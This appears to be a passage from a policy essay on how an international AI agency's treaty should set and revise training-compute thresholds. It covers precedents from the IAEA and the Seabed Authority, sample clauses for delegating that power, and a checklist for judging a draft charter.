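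*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more. Even so, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year.

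A fixed compute limit becomes looser as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that requirement halves every year, then after five years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will permit models that would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, 32 times the limit.

#### How an outdated number creates pressure

Suppose the agency finds a model that can design a pathogen and that took 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, just under the limit. The agency cannot infer a lower limit, because the text specifies the number. Its lawyers will look for a vaguer clause, such as the ban in Miotti's treaty on "other forms of highly dangerous" AI at any level of compute. The agency may be right about this model. But the treaty's vaguest words would then determine what is banned in place of the compute limit, and they can be applied to many other models.

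The agency would also be setting the compute limit, even without changing the number, if it decided by itself what counts toward it. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. On a literal reading, those operations would not count at all. A court would probably reject that result as absurd, but the agency would then have to invent a conversion rule, and the choice of rule could tighten or loosen the limit severalfold. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about whether a threshold should include compute used after the main training run.

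The agency can also come under pressure to enforce a limit less strictly. If hospitals and weather services wanted to train harmless models above the limit, inspectors might stop reporting those breaches. The agency would then be choosing which breaches to ignore, which is more discretion than most governments would knowingly grant.

#### Who should change the number

Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. States cannot amend a treaty that often, and the alternatives to amendment differ in whom they bind.

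| Method | Speed | Whom a change binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the treaty | Usually years | Everyone, or only those who accept, depending on the treaty | The number goes out of date while governments ratify |
| Technical annex with a right to opt out | Six months from notice in the Pandemic Agreement | Every party that does not object | The state with the most chips may object |
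| Decision of an organ, with no stated limits | Days or weeks | Everyone | Nobody can say where adjustment ends and new policy begins |
| Decision of an organ, within stated limits | Days or weeks | Everyone | The limits can go out of date too |

The EU has already delegated the task to its AI Office, and the American rule gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. A legislature or a court can correct those bodies fairly quickly. An international agency has no such supervisor, so its charter has to contain the limits.

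The IAEA's Statute offers a small precedent by setting one fixed limit on the Board's power to add to the list of special fissionable materials. The list may never include "source material", such as natural uranium. Miotti's draft sets no such limit on lowering the thresholds.

A delegation for AI could say:

> 1. The Council may change the training limit by a two-thirds majority, after publishing the evidence.
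>
> 2. A change shall keep the limit at the level of capability it corresponded to when this Treaty came into force.
>
> 3. The Council may not lower the limit more than tenfold in a year, or below 10²² FLOP.
>
> 4. A change lapses after two years unless the Conference confirms it.
>
> 5. These rules also apply to changes in what counts towards the limit.

The second paragraph is the most important. It lets the Council change the number to keep up with the technology, but not to make the policy stricter or looser, and it gives a court a standard to apply. It will also cause the most argument, since no single measure of capability is good enough. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't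 capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. The Council would have to rely on several tests and explain how it weighed them.

The floor in the third paragraph addresses the fear that the agency would grow into a general controller of AI. Below 10²² FLOP, inspectors would visit university departments and small companies. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved each year, a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and tracked that decline would reach the floor in six to seven years, or in about two and a half years if the compute needed fell sixfold each year. Governments would then have to decide by amendment whether they wanted the agency to supervise ordinary computing.

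That decision might come too late, which is the best argument against any floor. A temporary power to go below the floor would help. As adopted in 1982, the United Nations convention let the Seabed Authority's Council issue emergency orders to protect the marine environment by a three-quarters majority. The orders expired after 30 days unless the Council confirmed them by consensus, meaning that no member formally objected. The 1994 agreement replaced these voting rules. An AI agency could have a similar power, perhaps lasting 90 days, with one extension allowed by a vote short of consensus.

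On balance, drafters should strictly define the subjects an agency may cover but let it update numbers within set limits. An agency that takes up a new subject may place governments under an authority they never agreed to create. Updating a number within limits is consistent with what they agreed, and an agency that cannot do so will either become useless or look for power in vaguer clauses.

### A checklist for judging a draft

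A reader can use these questions to assess a draft charter. A weak clause may be tolerable if another clause makes up for it.

1. Which harmful uses of AI are outside the agency's purpose? If it is hard to name three, the purpose is too wide.
2. If developers found a dangerous new training method next year, which organ could respond, and how soon?
3. Does every function that requires entry, information or obedience come with a written power to demand it? Courts are reluctant to infer duties for states.
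4. Does any general clause refer to particular functions, or only to the agency's objective?
5. Who has to justify an unwritten power, and does the test distinguish between protecting staff and regulating members?
6. Do the exclusions apply to every organ? Would they still make sense if the technology changed completely?
7. May the agency continue its work after it has notified the Security Council of a breach?
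8. Can an outvoted minority get a binding ruling without the majority's help, and what happens to the disputed decision in the meantime?
9. For each number, who may change it, how far, on what evidence and for how long? Who decides what counts towards it?
10. Would an amendment take longer than the numbers are likely to stay useful?
11. Which powers lapse if the members do nothing?
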